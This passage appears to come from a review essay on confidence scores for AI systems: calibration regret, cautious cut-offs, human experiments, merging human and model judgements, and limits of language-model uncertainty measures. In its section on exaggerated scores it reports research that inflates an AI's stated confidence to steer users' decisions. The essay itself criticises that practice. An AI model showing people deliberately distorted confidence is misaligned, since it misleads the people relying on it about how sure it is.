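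Grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among outputs with the same score. For this group it is 0.75 × 0.10² + 0.25 × 0.30² = 0.03. The variance doesn't determine the regret exactly, because only the outputs on the wrong side of the threshold matter. But *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* shows that the regret must be between two bounds. If *V* is the variance, *c* the group's actual rate of being correct and *t* the threshold, and *c* is at or above *t*, the bounds per output are

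lowest regret = s × (V − (1 − c)(c − t)), or zero if this is negative

highest regret = (s/2) × (√(V + (c − t)²) − (c − t))

For the 400 invoices, the bounds total about 45 and 130, and the true figure of 125 is between them. Both bounds are highest when the group's actual rate equals the threshold. Any variation within the group then puts some outputs on the wrong side of the threshold, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated.

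Nobody can observe the true probability of a single case, so researchers have to estimate grouping loss indirectly. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide the cases that share a score into regions with similar inputs and compare how often the outcome occurs in each. The differences between regions give a minimum for the grouping loss, since more variation may remain within each region. They found grouping loss in widely used image and language models, especially on data that differed from the training data.

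*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* tests how much this matters in practice, using six existing hate speech detection models, 14 datasets and 11 decision thresholds between 1% and 99%. Estimated calibration regret was a good predictor of how much each model would gain from recalibration (r² = 0.88, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship), but ECE and other common calibration measures were very poor predictors. This agrees with the checking example, in which the same ECE did harm at one threshold but not at another.

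After recalibration, further training still improved the decisions. The estimated grouping regret accounted for about half of the variation in this extra gain, while ECE accounted for no more than a tenth. More elaborate recalibration methods did no better than isotonic regression, a simple method that fits a never-decreasing calibration curve. There therefore seems to be a limit to how much recalibration can improve decisions, and going beyond it requires improving the model or using more information about each case.

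These results support the view that discrimination matters more, but they don't show that AUROC is a good guide. The models' AUROC for separating hate speech from other posts also accounted for no more than a tenth of the extra gain. AUROC averages over all pairs of cases, including many whose cases are far from the threshold and would get the right decision anyway. A user needs scores that separate cases near the threshold, which a high AUROC doesn't guarantee.

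### A cut-off for someone who knows only how wrong the scores might be

A user without a calibration curve may still know roughly how far off the scores could be. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) looks for the cut-off that minimizes the worst possible regret in this situation. It assumes that the user knows the threshold *t* and a limit α on the miscalibration, but not whether the scores are too high or too low.

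Their example is a treatment that is worthwhile at a risk of 5% or more, because the benefit to a patient who needs it is 19 times the harm to one who doesn't. If the scores were calibrated, the doctor shouldn't treat a patient with a stated risk of 4%. But if the stated risk could be wrong by up to 8 points, the true risk could be anywhere from 0% to 12%. Regret is proportional to the distance between the true risk and the threshold, so treating is the safer choice, with a worst case of 5 points compared with 7 for not treating.

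The two worst cases are equal at a stated risk of 2%, where the true risk could be between 0% and 10%. The best cut-off is therefore 2% instead of 5%. In general, if no score is off by more than α, the cut-off is:

| Threshold set by costs | Best cut-off |
|---|---|
| Below α/2 | 0 (treat everyone) |
| Between α/2 and α | 2t − α |
| Between α and 1 − α | t (no change) |
| Between 1 − α and 1 − α/2 | 2t − (1 − α) |
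| Above 1 − α/2 | 1 (treat no one) |

The cut-off moves only near 0 and 1 because a probability can't go beyond these limits. In the middle of the scale, the true rate can be as far above the stated score as below it, so the two risks balance and the original threshold still applies. Near 0, the true rate can be much higher than the stated one but only a little lower, so the cut-off for treatment should be lower.

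The same rule applies to the invoice company from earlier, which should accept a reading if it has at least a 95% chance of being correct. If the company's scores could be off by 8 points, it should accept only readings with scores above 98%. If they could be off by 10 points or more, it should check every reading. But in the example with 1,000 outputs, the threshold is 80% and no score is off by more than 15 points, so the rule doesn't change the cut-off and the user still pays 1,050. To save the 150, the user has to know that the scores are too high and by how much.

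A limit on the *average* miscalibration, measured by ECE, is a weaker assurance, because a few scores could be very far off. The corresponding cut-off moves further and more abruptly. With a 5% treatment threshold, the cut-off is still 5% when the ECE limit is 5 points, but it is almost zero when the limit is about 5.3 points, so nearly everyone receives treatment.

Rothblum and Yona tested the ECE version on records of 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, using a model that predicts death within six months. The model's inputs did not include whether a patient had been short of oxygen before or at admission. The model was less well calibrated for patients who had been, and at some thresholds doctors would have done better without the model. The cautious cut-off, with a limit of 20 points, largely removed this harm. It also helped when the model was trained on few patients. But when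 the model was trained on many and was better calibrated, the same limit lost much of the model's benefit. Protecting against miscalibration in this way means giving up some benefit, and a user who overestimates the miscalibration gives it up unnecessarily.

### What weak discrimination costs

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated 25,000 answers from a language model that is wrong 25% of the time. They gave right and wrong answers overlapping ranges of confidence, then recalibrated the scores almost perfectly. AUROC was 0.71, within the range they found in published work on factual questions. They then raised the confidence cut-off, so that the system withheld more answers, until wrong answers fell from 25% to 5%. By that point, the system had also withheld 52% of the right answers.

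The 5% is a share of all questions, not of the answers users see. The system gives right answers to about 36% of the questions and wrong answers to 5%, so about 12% of its visible answers are wrong. The distributions in the simulation imply that the system would have to withhold about 97% of its right answers to get errors down to 5% of the visible answers.

Better discrimination reduces this loss. Yona and colleagues calculate that reaching the first target loses about 28% of the right answers at an AUROC of 0.85, and less than 5% at 0.95 or above. Recalibration can't help, because the scores were already calibrated. In the mathematics test by Del and colleagues, a second run raised AUROC to almost 0.85. If a similar improvement were possible on factual questions, the simulated system could give nearly half of the right answers it now withholds.

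*MedJev* (2026) describes a real model that shows much the same pattern. The model chooses among possible answers about medical images. Its scores are fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of 6% on 36,286 test cases, but only 62% of its answers are right. To reach 93% accuracy, it can answer only the 14% of cases in which it is most confident. A clinician would have to handle the other 86%, including nearly four-fifths of the cases the model got right.

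Withholding an answer is a greater loss than sending it for checking. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, reaching the 5% target means withholding about 59% of answers. If a reviewer checked these instead, users would still get the right answers among them, and the reviewer would not have to check the other 41%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs, as in the threshold rule. A fixed error target ignores these costs, and someone who can tolerate more errors can keep many more answers.

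The confidence that language models state in their answers often separates right answers from wrong ones less well than the scores in these examples do. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured this separation by AUROC for 33 models on multiple-choice exam questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.77 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.65, but GPT-5.4's results ranged from 0.82 in applied subjects to 0.54 in its weakest area. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on questions about tables, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than chance. The other four models' average confidence was between 95% and 99%.

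When scores bunch together like this, a cut-off does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. In one set of 123 answers in this band, its average confidence was 98.5%, but only 83% were right. Recalibrating the whole band to 83% would not show which answers to check. Across models from six companies, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or more.

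Even scores that are moderately good at telling right answers from wrong ones may bring little benefit if the system that takes over the doubtful cases is not much better than the original. Chaganti used GLiNER's scores to send the most doubtful documents from the small model to the large one. This did better than sending the same number of documents at random, but the improvement was clearly larger than chance would explain on only one of the three collections.

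### Experiments on people

The calculations so far are for a user who applies a cut-off exactly. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether better discrimination helps people who can use the scores as they like. Their 110 participants watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was the most common. They gave an answer, saw an AI's answer with a confidence score from 0 to 100, and could then change their own. Each participant worked with one of five simulated AIs for 100 trials.

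Li and Steyvers first calculated how accurate an ideal user would be. Such a user follows the AI whenever the AI's chance of being right, given its score, is higher than the user's own. Suppose the AI is right 66% of the time and the user 55%. If the scores don't discriminate between right and wrong answers at all, the user can only follow whichever of the two is more accurate overall, here the AI, and so is right 66% of the time. If the scores discriminate perfectly, the user follows the AI when it is right and relies on their own answer when it is wrong, so accuracy is 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.55, or about 85%. An AI that is right only 55% of the time but discriminates perfectly would bring the same user to about 80%.

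The last column of the table gives the result of their full formula for a user who has a 55% chance of being right on every trial.

| AI's accuracy | AUROC | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

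Among the four AIs with the same accuracy, better discrimination led to better final answers, and people got most of the improvement that the formula predicts. The AI that was right only 55% of the time helped people more than the three AIs that were more accurate but had lower AUROC. A company that chose between these systems on accuracy alone could therefore choose the less helpful one.

The formula also shows that discrimination doesn't matter when a user is only guessing. Such a user should always follow the AI, so the result depends only on the AI's accuracy. The income experiment by Zhang and colleagues came close to this situation, because people in it knew little that the AI did not.

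The experiment is good evidence that discrimination matters, but it doesn't show that discrimination matters more than calibration. Li and Steyvers report each AI's accuracy and AUROC but not its calibration, which may also have differed between the groups. Participants also saw the right answer after every trial, so they could learn what a given score meant for their AI. Someone who never gets this feedback might not adjust to miscalibrated scores, even if the scores separate right answers from wrong ones well.

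### The need for labelled data

The main objection to this view is that moving the cut-off is no easier than recalibrating. In the example with 1,000 outputs, the user saves 150 by moving the cut-off from 80% to 90%, but has to know that outputs with a score of 85% are right only 70% of the time. Learning that takes labelled outputs from where the system is used, and anyone who has them can recalibrate. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* itself describes the two remedies as equally costly. A user without labels doesn't know where to put the cut-off, and so can't dismiss miscalibration as a matter of choosing the right one.

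Knowing that AI systems are often overconfident is not enough to choose a good cut-off either. A cautious user who raised the cut-off to 96% would have to check all 1,000 outputs and would get no benefit from the scores. Cut-offs chosen elsewhere may not suit local documents or patients, and the calibration curve can change after a system is released. *Chinese Decision* recommends setting the cut-off on an application's own labelled data, even for the model that ranked its errors best.

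A user doesn't need many labels to detect a serious mistake. Distinguishing an actual rate of 70% from a threshold of 80% takes about 85 labelled outputs with similar scores, which give the measured rate a standard error of 5 points. If the actual rate were 78%, the user would need about 1,700 labels for the same certainty, but a wrong decision would lose only 0.10 per output, compared with 0.50 in the first case.

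A cut-off chosen on a small sample can still look better than it is, because the user picks the one that happened to do well. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) allows for this by measuring the error rate among the accepted answers in a labelled sample for each possible cut-off, then adding a margin for sampling error. The method chooses the cut-off that accepts the most answers while keeping this higher figure within the user's target. It works with any uncertainty score, calibrated or not. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) also separates the risk from choosing a cut-off on limited data from the question of whether the scores are calibrated. A user who wants a guaranteed error rate needs this kind of check even if the scores are calibrated.

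Unlike a new cut-off, recalibration works for every threshold. If a missed error becomes less harmful, or if a hospital uses the same risk score for two treatments, each user can apply the threshold rule to the recalibrated scores. A moved cut-off suits only one judgement of how bad each kind of mistake is, and someone has to return to the labelled data to find a new cut-off when that judgement changes. This matters most to a company that sells one system to many customers, because it doesn't know how bad each mistake would be for them and can't choose their cut-offs.

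Labels fix miscalibration more easily than poor discrimination. With enough labels, a user can recalibrate the scores or find the best cut-off, and either would cut the cost in the example from 1,050 to 900. To cut it to 775, the user would also have to discover that handwritten invoices are less reliable and treat them differently, which requires labels for each kind of invoice and information besides the score.

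## The view that a score should suit the person who reads it

People don't apply the threshold rule exactly. They may ignore good advice because its score seems low, or weigh it against information the model doesn't have. The best score to show them may therefore differ from the one that best describes the model. Some researchers have tried exaggerating scores to make up for the way people discount advice. Others would keep scores truthful but take account of what the reader already believes.

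### Exaggerated scores that improved decisions

The main evidence for exaggeration comes from four tasks in which Vodrahalli and colleagues asked people to choose between two answers about the period of a painting, the American city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or a person's income level. Participants set a pointer on a scale to show which answer they favoured and how strongly. They then saw advice marked on the same scale and could move the pointer. The advice was the average response of earlier participants, used in place of an AI's output, and it was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074. Confidence in a right answer raised participants' pay and confidence in a wrong one lowered it, but they didn't find out which answers were right.

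In a first round, people changed their response only about half the time. The researchers described this behaviour in two steps: a person decides whether to respond to the advice at all and, if so, how far to move. They trained a small neural network to predict each step from the person's first response, the advice and facts such as age and sex. Then they searched for the change in the scores that would lead these simulated people to the best final answers, using the formula

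log-odds of shown confidence = α × log-odds of original confidence + β

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50%. Raising α makes confident advice more extreme, and β sets the minimum confidence shown. If β is 1, advice that started at 50% appears as 73%. The best version had a large β, so even the weakest advice looked fairly confident. The formula keeps the recommended answer and the order of the scores the same, so it changes calibration but not discrimination.

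The researchers then recruited 50 new Americans for each task and randomly gave each person either the original or the exaggerated advice. Exaggeration raised final accuracy in nearly all the tasks. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports gains of about 2 to 6 percentage points and gives the example of a 70% score shown as 80%. Among British participants, who did only two of the tasks, accuracy rose by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. These separate figures are rough because each version of a task had only about 25 people per country, but chance is unlikely to explain the combined gain (p = 0.009).

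The likely reason is that people relied too little on advice that was more accurate than their own judgment. In the first round, they were right 64% to 73% of the time alone and 74% to 77% of the time after seeing advice that was about 80% accurate. They would have done better to follow the advice every time, so almost anything that pushed them towards it would have helped.

The benefit depends on how much more accurate the adviser is than the person. In the later experiment, the advice on paintings was right 90% of the time, while people in the first round had been right 64% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, the advice would be right in 84% of disagreements. On the income questions, where the advice was right 78% of the time and people 70%, it would be right in only 60% of disagreements. An extra switch to the advice should therefore improve accuracy much more on paintings,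 and the gains were larger on the two tasks with the more accurate advice.

This may also explain the opposite result in the photograph experiment described earlier, where overconfident scores helped people less than calibrated ones. The AI in that experiment was only slightly more accurate than its users, so they had little to gain from a more persuasive AI.

In theory, the right correction to a confidence score depends on how readily people follow the AI. Suppose they follow it only if its confidence is at least ten points above their own. Someone who is 70% sure would ignore a calibrated score of 75% but follow the same advice if the score were exaggerated to 81%. Vodrahalli and colleagues point out that if people deferred too easily instead, the AI should understate its confidence.

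### When the reader knows something the model doesn't

A calibrated score can also be a poor guide for someone who reads it sensibly. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) considers a person who has information the model lacks. It assumes that this person is rational in a modest sense: if they would act at some level of their own confidence and the AI's, they would also act if either were higher.

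In this invented example, an AI scores scans for the chance of a tumour. A doctor who has also talked to the patients has a strong or weak suspicion about each patient. An operation is worthwhile if the chance of a tumour is at least 75%.

| AI's score | Doctor's suspicion | Patients | With a tumour | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Strong | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 60% | Weak | 50 | 25 | 50% |
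| 40% | Strong | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| 40% | Weak | 80 | 24 | 30% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 100 patients with a score of 60% have a tumour, as do 40 of the 100 with a score of 40%. The doctor's suspicion is also a good indicator of a tumour. But among the patients the doctor strongly suspects, those with the lower score have a tumour more often. This could happen if the doctor's suspicion at 60% usually comes from the same shadow on the scan that raised the AI's score, while at 40% it usually comes from symptoms that are not in the AI's data.

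The best policy is to operate only on the 20 patients with a strong suspicion and a score of 40%. A doctor who takes a higher score as stronger evidence will never find this policy, because if they operate at 40%, they will also operate at 60%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many such situations, in which the scores are perfectly calibrated but no reader who is rational in their sense can make the best decisions.

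Their remedy is to calibrate the score within each level of the reader's own confidence. The doctor first records a suspicion, and the system then shows the actual rate for that combination. After a strong suspicion, the two scores become 70% and 80%, and after a weak one they become 50% and 30%. A doctor who operates at 75% or above now makes the right decision every time. The doctor's suspicion adds information that reduces grouping loss, so the new scores are more informative than the old ones and still calibrated. However, someone must collect labelled cases for every level of the reader's confidence.

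To see whether this matters in practice, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed data from 471 Americans who had done the four tasks on paintings, cities, sarcasm and income. Higher AI scores raised people's confidence whatever they had first thought, as the argument assumes. The cities task was the only one where the actual rates almost always rose with both the person's confidence and the AI's, and the only one where people with advice had a better AUROC than the AI alone. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers advise caution.

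### A card game with adjusted scores

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) later tested the idea directly in an experiment with about 400 people. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They stated their confidence that the card was red, saw the AI's percentage and could then revise their guess.

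Three groups had the same calibrated AI, but the researchers chose the visible cards differently for each. In one group, the cards tended to pull people's confidence towards the AI's score, so the actual chance of red more often fell as both the person's confidence and the AI's rose. In another, the cards pulled people's confidence away from the score, and in the third they were random. Such reversals were smaller in these two groups, and people in them were at least 15 percentage points more likely than those in the first group to correct a first guess that was not the best one.

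That difference is weak evidence about how to design a score, because the researchers changed what people knew, not the score. The AI and the participants also disagreed less often in the first group, so the AI may have had fewer chances to correct a mistake. The best accuracy a rational reader could reach was nearly the same in all three groups, so the theorem can't explain much of the difference.

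A fourth group provides the better test. Its members saw cards chosen as in the first group, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's scores within four levels of the player's confidence, using data from another 302 people. The largest reversal fell from 20 points to 12. Participants became about 2 points more likely to end with the best guess, whether their first guess was wrong or right, although the evidence was strong only when it was right. The gain is small for a method that needs so much data, but the correction was incomplete, and finer adjustment might achieve more.

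Ordinary calibration measures would not have revealed the problem. Of the three groups with unadjusted scores, the one with the largest reversals had the lowest ECE (0.036, compared with 0.055 and 0.090).

### Percentages and frequencies

The wording of a score may matter as much as its value. Nalisnick and colleagues cite *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) as finding that confidence scores helped people whether or not they were calibrated, but the paper's experiment does not support that summary.

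Cao and colleagues asked 50 people without medical training to judge whether 15 skin lesions were cancerous. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and could then switch. The AI was right on 12 of the 15. One group saw no confidence score, one saw a raw percentage (88% on average), one saw a calibrated percentage (80% on average), and one saw the calibrated score as a frequency.

If a score guides people well, they should switch to the AI's answer more readily when the AI is more confident, but only the people who saw frequencies did. Calibrating the percentage made no significant difference, but neither the calibrated nor the uncalibrated percentage had a measurable effect. No display significantly reduced over-reliance. When the AI was wrong and disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 44% of the time without a score and 50% to 61% of the time with one. Each group had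 only about a dozen people, so the experiment could have missed real differences.

The success of the frequencies doesn't show that calibration is irrelevant, because they weren't compared with uncalibrated frequencies. The wording was also unusual because it applied the score twice. A score of 72% became a statement that, in 100 similar samples, the AI would call 72 benign and 51 of those would actually be benign. By the same method, a score of 90% would become 81 out of 90. Someone who looked only at the number of samples that were actually benign would see a gap of 30 between the two cases instead of 18, which may have made the difference between weak and strong advice easier to notice.

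### Learning from cautious scores

Exaggerated scores are meant to improve a decision while the AI is present. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports a November 2026 experiment on what people learn from scores and retain when the AI is gone. In it, 300 novices estimated the chance that pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells and learned the correct answer after each. Then they judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each. In a final test, they had neither the AI nor the answers.

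Three groups of 100 people saw predictions from an AI that was right about 94% of the time. The first group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given that accuracy. The second saw recalibrated probabilities, which were at most 10% or at least 90% for over 80% of the cells. The third saw only the predicted category.

Only the cautious display improved people's own calibration. Among those who saw it, ECE fell by 4.6 percentage points between the first phase and the final test. The fitted calibration curves imply that when a typical person in this group said 90%, the actual rate was about 68% at first and 77% at the end. Accuracy rose by about three or four points in every group, with no clear difference between them.

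The participants' estimates had therefore become less extreme in general, without the participants learning which cells were difficult. This fits other evidence that people's confidence drifts towards that of an AI they work with. At the start, they were right only about 70% of the time, yet nearly half of their estimates were at most 10% or at least 90%. The recalibrated AI's estimates were even more extreme, which was justified for the AI but too certain for a novice.

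Exaggerated and cautious scores help in different situations because they correct different mistakes. In the tasks with paintings and cities, people gave too little weight to an adviser who was better than they were, and bolder scores brought their final answers closer to its advice. In the blood-cell experiment, people were too sure of their own judgements, and seeing more cautious scores from the AI made them less sure. A hospital that used an AI both to support diagnoses and to train junior doctors could want a different display for each purpose. The blood-cell experiment doesn't show how the cautious display would affect assisted decisions, because participants couldn't revise their estimates after seeing the AI's.

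### Combining a person's answer with a model's

Software can also combine the model's judgement with the person's, so that nobody has to interpret a score. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this still requires knowing what the person knows. They assume that the person and the model are each calibrated for some way of grouping cases, and examine how merging the model's probabilities with the person's answer affects that calibration.

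The merged score can stay calibrated within the model's groups but generally not within the person's. A doctor who is 55% sure of a tumour and one who is 95% sure may both enter "tumour", so the program receives the same input from both. In a simulation, the merged score had an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero within the model's groups. Within the person's groups, the error was 0.09 when the person and the model relied on overlapping information and 0.14 when their information was separate.

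A common way of merging a person's answer with a model's score assumes that the two are independent once the truth is known. Suppose the model gives an 80% chance of a tumour, which is odds of 4 to 1. The doctor also says "tumour", and says so for 80% of patients who have one and 20% of those who don't. Under the independence assumption, the doctor's answer multiplies the odds by 4, giving 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the doctor looked at the same scan and the model had already extracted everything useful from it, the chance is still 80%, and the merged figure counts the same evidence twice.

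When a program combines a model's scores with a person's answers, a better-calibrated model can make the result worse. Nalisnick and colleagues merged a classifier's scores with the answers of people who had seen the same images, and the best-calibrated version of the classifier never gave the best result. In a second test, they used pictures of skin lesions and simulated people. The best-calibrated classifier gave the best combination when the simulated person knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, but the worst-calibrated one gave the highest accuracy when the simulated person saw the same image as the classifier. The best score to supply therefore depends on what the person knows, even when the score goes to a program.

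Private knowledge causes more trouble when a router gives each case to either the person or the model. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time on a certain kind of case and the doctor 70%, so the router sends all of these cases to the model. The doctor might hear a telling symptom in half of them and be right 95% of the time on that half, but only 45% on the rest. Sending only the first half to the doctor would raise accuracy to 85%, but the router has no data that separates the two halves. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that combining predictions works better than delegating in such cases.

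### Why calibration alone can't guarantee a good combination

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that following whichever of the person and the model is more confident isn't safe, even if both are calibrated. The following invented example has 350 yes-or-no questions, and half of the correct answers in each row are "yes".

| Person's confidence | Model's confidence | Answers | Questions | Who is right |
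|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Same | 270 | Both |
| 60% | 60% | Same | 20 | Neither |
| 90% | 60% | Different | 30 | Model |
| 60% | 90% | Different | 30 | Person |

A person and a model answer the same 350 questions. When the person is 90% confident, they are right on 270 of 300 questions, and when they are 60% confident, they are right on 30 of 50. The same is true of the model, so both are perfectly calibrated, and each is right on 300 questions, or 86%. But whenever they disagree, the more confident one is wrong. Following the more confident answer gives 270 right answers, or 77%, which is worse than using either alone.

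The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, including averaging and majority voting. Unless a rule essentially always follows the same party, it does worse than the least accurate party in some situation. The rule can safely let another party overrule that one only when the other party's calibrated probability is exactly 0% or 100%. A probability of 95% isn't enough, because it may no longer be calibrated among the cases where the two parties disagree.

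The result means that calibration alone can't guarantee that such a rule will work, not that such rules usually fail. Peng and colleagues explain that successful methods rely on something more, such as independent mistakes or data on how the parties' predictions and the outcomes are related. Someone who had the table above would follow the *less* confident party in every disagreement and get 330 questions right, or 94%. Calibrating a score at each level of the reader's confidence requires the same kind of data.

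### Objections

An exaggerated score misleads its reader. A doctor who should act only when the chance is at least 75% would wrongly act on a 70% chance shown as 80%. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept this criticism and say that their method isn't suitable for practical use. Zou, one of the three researchers, told Stanford HAI that even well-calibrated advice can't prevent every mistake, because a fallible person makes the final decision. This is true, but it doesn't justify giving that person a false number.

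*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* rejects secret changes to scores and recommends keeping the model's calibrated probability available and disclosing any altered version made for teaching. But disclosure might undo the benefit of exaggerating scores during a decision. In the photograph experiment's follow-up, people relied on the AI too little once they knew its scores were miscalibrated. Scores calibrated to the reader's confidence avoid this problem because they are true, even when two doctors with different suspicions see different scores for the same scan. That difference would need explaining.

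Another objection is that the gain from exaggeration may depend on the people and the task. The British results are a partial answer, but they cover only the two tasks with the most accurate advice, and Vodrahalli and colleagues tested no experts. In their simulations, exaggeration raised accuracy by 3.1 points when the advice was right 85% of the time and by only 0.7 points when it was right 75%. If the advice were right 60% of the time and people were right 70%, and their mistakes were independent, the advice would be wrong in 61% of disagreements, and making it more persuasive would usually do harm. A company would have to know how accurate its AI is compared with its users, and check again whenever either changed.

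Users may also adapt to exaggerated scores. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that people's behaviour stays the same, and their participants never learned which answers were right. Someone who sees the outcomes could discover that advice shown as 80% is right only 70% of the time and start to discount it. If the company then exaggerated more, users could discount the scores further.

Adaptation is less of a threat to truthful scores and can even help. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies how quickly someone could learn when to follow an AI if they see the outcome of every case. With four levels of their own confidence and ten possible AI scores, they would generally have to learn the best decision for each of 40 combinations. If the chance of the outcome never falls as both confidences rise, they need to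 learn only four cut-offs, one for each level of their own confidence. The total loss from learning over *T* decisions then grows no faster than about √(4 × *T* × log *T*), however many scores the AI uses. Without this condition, the worst-case loss grows at least as fast as √(4 × 10 × *T*).

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this with learning algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that looked for cut-offs lost less than one that treated each combination separately, except on the income task, where the condition was far from met. People may not learn as efficiently as these algorithms. The analysis also assumes that the AI and its relation to the user's confidence don't change, but that relation probably changes with use. In the blood-cell experiment, 100 examples of a cautious AI changed what people meant by 90%, and a score calibrated to their earlier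 confidence would then need new labelled data.

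## The view that present uncertainty estimates give false assurance

Recalibrating a score, moving its cut-off or adjusting it to the reader makes sense only if the score contains information about whether the output is correct. *Position*, by Chen and colleagues, takes the most sceptical view, arguing that many scores for language models mainly measure how stable a model's answers are. A stable answer can still be wrong, and a reader who sees 95% beside one may skip a check they would otherwise have made.

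### What each score measures

A token probability measures how likely the model was to write a particular token, given its training and the wording of the question, so it misses errors that the model is as likely to write as facts. A model can make such errors even when it can produce the right answer. *HACK* (2025) looks for them by taking questions that a model consistently answers correctly when asked directly, then changing the prompt without changing its meaning. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that many such errors come with high token probabilities and little variation between answers.

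Stated confidence measures what the model has learned to write when asked how sure it is. A related method, P(true), prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to the word "True" as the score. Both methods use the same model to answer and to judge, so they can miss errors caused by something false it learned in training.

Agreement between samples measures how concentrated the model's answers are. It misses any error that the model repeats.

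### The same wrong answer ten times out of ten

Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in ten runs out of ten. The capital is Canberra, but the agreement score is 10/10 = 1. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning, is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the lowest possible value. On another question, the model gives the right answer seven times and the same wrong answer three times. Agreement is 0.7, and entropy is about 0.61 (−0.7 × ln 0.7 − 0.3 × ln 0.3). A user who accepts only answers with an agreement score of at least 0.8 would accept Sydney and send the right answer to the second question for checking.

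More runs wouldn't help. If the model names Sydney 99% of the time, a thousand runs would measure that rate more precisely but add no information about Australia. *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains that entropy compares an answer only with the other answers the model might give. Recalibration wouldn't separate Sydney from correct unanimous answers, since they all have the same score.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. They took each model's most likely answer to a question, generated 15 more with some randomness, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same wrong meaning. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. For example, a small model might make 40 varying errors and 10 self-consistent ones,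 while a larger model makes 10 of each. The larger model is much more accurate, but comparing its answers can reveal only half of its errors, compared with four-fifths of the small model's.

Tan and colleagues also measured how well several scores separated right answers from each kind of error. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two question sets.

| Score | Errors that vary between runs | Self-consistent errors |
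|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(true) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

The poor result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition, because the researchers selected errors on which the model's answers didn't vary. The results for the other two scores are more informative because those scores don't depend on repeated answers, yet they also got worse on these errors. Replacing agreement with another score from the same model therefore solves only part of the problem.

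### The clustering critique

A clustering algorithm sorts items into groups without knowing the correct groups, so it can measure how tight and well separated its groups are, but not whether they correspond to anything real. *Position* claims that the main uncertainty methods for language models work the same way. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, and graph methods link similar answers and estimate the number of distinct meanings.

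P(true) fits this description less well, because it judges a single answer. The evidence that it is also a form of clustering is a plot of one model's internal values in which high-scoring and low-scoring answers lie apart, but that separation would be unsurprising for any score computed from those values. The critique also doesn't cover raw token probabilities, ensembles of separate models, or classifiers trained on labelled answers.

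One of the paper's three criticisms is that the scores depend too much on the choice of method and settings. Chen and colleagues used three methods to score Qwen2.5-32B's answers to a set of science questions, then compared the 10% of answers that each method rated most uncertain. For semantic entropy and P(true), the overlap was 0.08 (the number of answers on both lists divided by the number on either), so the lists had about 15% of their answers in common. Two random lists would share 10%. The closest pair of methods, P(true) and a graph method, shared about 37%. The scores also depend on settings such as the sampling temperature, which controls randomness. When it is near zero, the model gives the same answer every time, so measured agreement is always perfect.

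The low overlap means that these methods can't all be good at finding the answers most likely to be wrong, though one or more may still be. This result comes from one model and one set of questions. Someone with labelled answers could find out which method and settings work best.

The second criticism is that researchers mistake consistency for truth. *Position* argues that good average results hide this because most errors in the tests are easy ones on which the model's answers vary. Tan and colleagues' results support this point. But *Position* acknowledges that researchers usually calculate AUROC from labels of which answers were correct, so the tests do compare scores with the truth. Yona and colleagues cite an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of models and tasks. An agreement score is therefore evidence about correctness, although it is no evidence against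 an error the model always repeats.

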